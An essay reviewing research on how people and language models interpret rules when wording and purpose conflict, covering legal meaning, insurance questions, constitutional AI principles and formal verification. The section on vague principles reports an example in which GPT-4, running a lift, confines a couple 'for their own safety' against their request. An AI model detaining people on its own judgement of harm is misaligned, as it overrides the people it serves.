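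Language models learn from text that includes plenty about war memorials, and a user can tell them a rule's purpose as well as its wording. This makes them much better equipped to handle the memorial truck, but people disagree about what to do when a rule's wording and purpose conflict.

### How people weigh wording and purpose

*An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) gave 200 volunteers four rules, each with a stated purpose. One banned shoes in a flat to keep the floor clean.

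| What the visitor breaks | Example | Estimated share who saw a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and purpose | Dirty boots | 93% |
| Wording only | Brand new shoes | 62% |
| Purpose only | Muddy bare feet | 22% |
| Neither | Clean bare feet | 4% |

The percentages cover all four rules. Wording mattered more than purpose for every rule except the park rule, and the pattern was much the same among volunteers with legal training. For the park rule, the researchers had used a toy car as their example of something that breaks only the wording, but most volunteers apparently didn't think a toy car was a car, so even the researchers misjudged what the wording covered.

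In another of their experiments, a restaurant owner banned dogs after one annoyed the customers. Volunteers thought a robot dog would bother customers almost as much as a badly behaved real one, but only 27% said it broke the rule, compared with 96% for the real dog. They split almost evenly over a guide dog, with 48% seeing a violation, so any single answer about it would contradict about half of them.

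Purpose had more influence when the wording was unclear and each volunteer answered only one question. In one of these cases, a driver dictated a message by voice where texting while driving was banned. Across 24 such cases, judgements that someone had broken the rule correlated about as strongly with moral blame (0.61) as with judgements that they had broken its wording (0.55). Struchiner and colleagues concluded that people rely more on moral considerations when they judge spontaneously and more on the text when they analyse the case.

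A rule's purpose can also change what people think its words cover. In *On the context dependence of artifact noun interpretation*, Waldon, Condoravdi and colleagues showed people twelve rules with pictures of objects and asked which objects each rule applied to. One rule banned electronic devices from a theatre. People chose a torch most often when the theatre's managers were worried about distracting light, and they chose a portable stereo less often then than when the managers were worried about noise. Almost nobody chose a candle, whatever the reason for the rule.

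Waldon and colleagues summarised the results with a formula in which both ratings run from 0 to 1:

score = 0.758 × (membership of the category) + 0.242 × (the property the rule is aimed at)

The higher an object's score, the more likely people are to apply the rule to it. One of the twelve rules banned vehicles from a town square. Suppose people rate a delivery robot 0.5 as a vehicle, 0.1 for noise and 0.6 for danger to pedestrians. Its score is 0.40 if the rule is meant to keep the square quiet and 0.52 if it is meant to keep people safe, which could change whether some people apply the rule. But for about 72% of the objects, the stated reason made little difference. The formula also predicted people's choices only slightly better than category membership alone, with a correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.90.

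### Asking GPT what a vehicle is

Judges usually determine a word's ordinary meaning by consulting a dictionary or their own intuition. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams (2024) tested whether a language model could do better. Their benchmark was a survey by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, in which Americans said whether each of 25 things was a vehicle. The share who said yes was 97% for a truck, 67% for a bicycle, 66% for a Second World War truck, 51% for a wheelchair and 19% for a drone.

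The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and asked about each object 100 times to get a spread of answers like that of a population. They were worried that GPT-4, though more accurate, would hide the minority view. They tried four prompts:

1. "Is the following a vehicle?" The model was far more certain than people. It answered "yes" every time for 11 objects, and usually called wheelchairs, toy cars and drones vehicles.
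2. Define "vehicle" first, then classify the object. The definitions were sensible, but the model became even more certain, with 12 objects at 100%.
3. Estimate what percentage of people said yes. The answers varied widely and averaged out near the middle for almost every object.
4. Estimate how many people said yes on a scale of seven phrases, from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all". This came much closer to the survey, and a statistical test no longer found a significant difference.

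The last result, which Engel and McAdams call a success, is weaker than it sounds. They found the successful prompt by checking the results of four prompts against known answers, which a judge with a new word wouldn't have. Their test also compared only the overall spread of the 25 percentages, so it would have given the same result if the model had swapped the figures for trucks and crutches. The benchmark may be rough too. The survey had 2,835 participants, but every percentage for "vehicle" is a multiple of 1/73, which suggests that only 73 people answered these questions. With so few people, the wheelchair's 51% could easily be off by ten points.

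They then told the model why the council had banned vehicles from the park, giving one of six reasons, such as noise, accidents or damage to the grass. The reason made little difference. The model was still unlikely to count objects that look nothing like a vehicle, even if they might cause the same trouble, and it still counted obvious vehicles when the reason hardly applied to them. People in the study by Waldon and colleagues also changed their minds about only a minority of objects, so the model's behaviour isn't necessarily a fault. But this model would have been little help to a council that cared more about keeping the park quiet than about the word "vehicle".

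### Nine ways to ask the same question

American judges have begun to consult language models. In a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered an in-ground trampoline, Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of the word. He argued that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they are trained on text ranging from novels to gossip magazines. In a later case he used them more modestly, alongside dictionaries.

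Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this with 138 questions about insurance, each already answered by an average of about 30 people. They gave 15 models nine versions of every question. Some versions reversed the order of "yes" and "no", some added a "not", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and question, at least one version produced a different decision from the others.

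This figure makes the models look worse than they are. One of the nine versions asked whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered, which confuses people too. GPT-4 gave the same decision in at least seven of the nine versions for 125 of the 138 questions. But even without the four most troublesome versions, there was complete agreement on only a third of the questions. A lawyer who wanted a particular answer could keep rewording the question until the model gave it.

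GPT-4's answers also agreed best with people's. When the cutoff between "covered" and "not covered" was chosen using the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority 83% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have matched it 61% of the time. One of GPT-4's worst mistakes involved a situation the policy's authors probably hadn't imagined. A sculptor fills her bath with paint to dip her sculptures in, the bath cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her insurance covers damage from a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the paint damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered".

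Purushothama and colleagues concentrated on older models with little or no training beyond following instructions, and they looked only at the first word of each answer. Their results count against the judge's argument by showing that reading a lot of text isn't enough for reliable interpretation. The results don't show how well a current model would do if it reasoned about the policy before answering.

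### Do models follow the wording or the purpose?

Models may do well on the park rule only because their training text includes decades of arguments about it. To rule this out, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan wrote new versions of published cases after the models' training data ended (*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, 2025). The four rules banned vehicles in a park, dogs in a restaurant, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. In the new restaurant cases, a well-behaved service dog broke only the rule's wording, and a squawking parrot broke only its purpose. The researchers compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with 115 people, who rated on a seven-point scale whether the rule had been broken.

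A rule's wording and its purpose both affected every model's ratings, as they did people's. People and all four models also gave the wording slightly less weight in the new cases than in the old ones, which nobody had predicted. Memorised answers can't easily explain that result, because no answers to the new cases had been published.

Among the models, violating the rule's wording raised the rating by 3.1 to 4.2 points in the old cases and 2.6 to 3.5 in the new ones. Violating its purpose raised the rating by 1.7 to 2.6 points in the old cases and 2.4 to 3.2 in the new ones. The models therefore relied more on wording than on purpose in the old cases, and almost equally on both in the new ones.

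A second set of smaller models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results when the researchers changed the instructions or reversed the rating scale. The models' average ratings usually correlated at about 0.9 with people's, and the lowest correlation was 0.78. The correlations are high partly because half the cases were easy ones in which the rule's wording and purpose agreed, so a model could misjudge quite a few of the cases where they conflicted and still score well.

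Nunes and colleagues also reminded models that they had four seconds to answer. People give a rule's purpose more weight when they must answer within four seconds than when they must wait 15. The reminder should make no difference to a model that outputs a single number, because it takes the same time whatever the prompt says about deadlines. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 rightly ignored it, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus changed some of their ratings, and all four of the newer, smaller models were affected too. Giving models more time to reason made no detectable difference for most of them, though Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss gave purpose somewhat more weight.

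These results are compatible with the instability that Purushothama and colleagues found, because Nunes and colleagues averaged many ratings. The averages depended on the factors that should matter, but an individual decision can still flip when the question changes, especially in a close case. An insurer that acts on a single answer is exposed to that instability.

Models may rely even more on formal authority when they decide court cases. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a GPT model an appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 judges, and asked it to explain each decision briefly. The model mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges. It never mentioned policy, which 16% of the judges did. Judges and models don't always state their real reasons, but a reader would learn little from the model's explanations about whether a precedent still made sense for new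 facts.

### Vague principles and five judges

The principles that AI companies write for their models can be much vaguer than rules about vehicles and dogs, which at least concern visible objects. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with an example in which GPT-4 controls a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm through inaction. The model is told that the city is in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple who seem unaware of this ask for the lobby, it shuts the doors and keeps them in the lift for their own safety. Later it lets them out because holding them any longer might do more harm than good. The first law permits both decisions, depending on what counts as harm.

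Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has used written principles in a training method called constitutional AI. A model answers a request, criticises its answer in light of a randomly chosen principle, and then revises the answer. Later, a model judges which of two answers better follows a principle, and training favours the kind of answer it picks. If the judging model interprets a principle strangely, the trained model learns that interpretation.

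Luxi He and colleagues at Princeton and the Carnegie Endowment tested how much interpretations vary by turning Anthropic's 2023 principles into 56 rules. Five open models then judged whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed to some extent in more than half of a sample of 1,000 conversations. For two rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in over 85% of conversations. One requires an answer to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other requires it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

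Five judges who ignored the conversations and said "yes" at random 68% of the time would also disagree in about 85% of cases. A single model that interpreted the rule differently from the other four could produce the same figure, so the figure doesn't show that all five were confused. The second rule is also hard to apply to, say, a request for a pasta recipe. A helpful recipe doesn't indicate any desire about humanity, so a strict judge could fail it.

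By default, all five models leaned towards broad interpretations, which resemble reading for purpose, over narrow ones, which keep to the text. Nunes and colleagues often found that wording had a stronger influence. The difference is probably due to the rules themselves, since "No dogs" has a fairly clear text to follow, while a principle about benefiting humanity offers little except its purpose.

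### Rewriting the rule

The first remedy is to change the rule until interpreters agree about it. He and colleagues simulated twelve interpreters by giving one model twelve strategies based on principles that lawyers use to read statutes. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and a program kept the one that caused the least disagreement. In another version, the smaller model learned by trial and error and was rewarded for agreement and penalized for large edits.

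They measured disagreement as entropy:

D = −(sum of P(y) × log₂ P(y) over the possible answers y)

Here P(y) is the share of interpreters who give answer y. With yes-or-no answers, D is 0 if all twelve agree, 0.41 if one dissents and 1 if they split evenly. The researchers tried this on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement among the twelve interpreters, and tested the results on 5,000 new conversations. Three of the rules changed as follows:

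| Original rule | Revised rule | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 to 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 to 0.096 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 to 0.033 |

The improvement in the last row is like going from one dissenter in every conversation to one dissenter in every twelfth.

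Seven people checked the revisions, and most of them saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first two revisions replace a duty to do something with a ban on doing the opposite. A pasta recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture, so interpreters can disagree about whether it follows the original rule, but it clearly complies with the new one. Some of the extra agreement therefore probably comes from requiring less of the model. For example, the revised rule no longer requires it to object when a user defends slavery, even if the authors wanted that.

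### Fixing how to read it

The second remedy is to keep the rule as written and give every judge the same strategy for interpreting it, such as reading it narrowly. The researchers tested this with the five models on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules the models had disagreed on most. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no strategy. Many strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit.

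A company that uses this remedy has to choose the strategy, and that choice can decide the outcome. The memorial truck has to stay out under a narrow reading of the park rule but can probably come in under a broad one, and instructing five models to use either reading could make them agree.

Agreement doesn't make a decision right, though. Three of the 15 models in the insurance study gave the same answer to all 138 questions in the basic version. A council could get every judge to agree by changing its rule to "no object with an engine", but that would exclude both the memorial and motorised wheelchairs. He and colleagues acknowledge that a rule revised by their method may no longer do what its author intended. The twelve interpreters in their first experiment were one model given different instructions, so they may all miss things that people would notice.

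Developers now use both written policies and general guidance on how to interpret them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reads a company's own policy each time it classifies something, so the company can change the policy without retraining the model. The company can therefore correct a rule quickly once someone notices an unforeseen case. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic explains its reasons at length and generally prefers judgement to strict rules. Where the text needs interpreting, Anthropic wants Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent. This is demanding because two careful readers can disagree about which reading that is.

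### Deciding without saying so

A model that chooses one interpretation of an unclear rule often doesn't mention the others. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* gives the example of an Iowa school district that had to comply with a law against library books depicting "sex acts". In 2023 the district used ChatGPT to screen the whole catalogue instead of reviewing each book. ChatGPT therefore made many of the decisions about what counts as depicting a sex act in a novel or a health textbook, and a list of titles wouldn't show which decisions were close.

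People also routinely decide what unclear words mean, often without much thought. The paper argues that language models differ in three ways. They are so cheap and convenient that one model's interpretation can spread widely. Users tend to treat a model's polished answer as final, though they might argue with a colleague's opinion. And a chatbot's answer lacks the named decision-maker and the way to appeal that a court or agency usually provides.

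According to the paper, a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful. A refund chatbot would be frustrating to use if it discussed the meaning of "damage" with every customer. The problem arises when the choice matters and someone would have wanted to contest it. A chatbot could disclose its choice in a sentence, for instance by telling the customer that it treated a screen cracked on the doorstep as damaged in transit, and that an employee can review that decision.

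Engel and McAdams make the best case for using models despite these problems. Lawyers and judges will use models anyway because they are easy to use, so it is better to find out which methods work. A proper survey of ordinary meaning costs more than most clients can pay, while anyone can run a prompt a hundred times. Judges' intuitions aren't necessarily a safer guide. In a US Supreme Court opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that a babysitter told to "make sure the kids have fun" would exceed the instruction by taking them on an overnight trip to an amusement park. When researchers asked the public, 92% said the trip didn't violate the instruction.

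This argument supports using a model as one source of evidence about what a word means to most people. It gives much less support to letting a model make the final decision, particularly about something new. If most people have never thought about delivery robots, the word's ordinary meaning may not settle whether it covers them.

### Checking the steps that a program can check

*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes separating judgement from deduction. A language model would translate the law into a formal language, and another program would check that each step follows from the previous ones. For a filing deadline or a tax calculation, the program could guarantee that the result follows from the translated rules. For an unclear word, it could check only that the argument covers every required point in a valid order, and the system would mark where it had used judgement.

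The formal language extends Catala, a programming language for statutes, which often state a general rule followed by exceptions. Suppose a park rule bans vehicles, with one exception that lets emergency services in and another that keeps all traffic off the grass. Catala handles a case as follows:

- If exactly one exception applies, the program uses that exception's result.
- If two or more apply, it reports a conflict.
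- If none applies and the general rule's condition is met, it uses the general rule.
- If none applies and the condition isn't met, it reports a gap.

An ambulance crossing the grass to reach an injured child falls under both exceptions, so the program reports a conflict instead of choosing one. This is an advantage over a model that answers straight away. Writing a law as code has exposed an error in the software that calculates French family benefits.

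But the translation can be wrong. In one test on French tax law, 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote was grammatically valid, and valid code can still misstate the law. The larger system is only a proposal, which Heydari and Leowald illustrate with worked examples. The program still can't decide whether a delivery robot is a vehicle, because the language model has to enter that as a premise. The proposed system visibly marks that premise, so the council knows which step to argue about.
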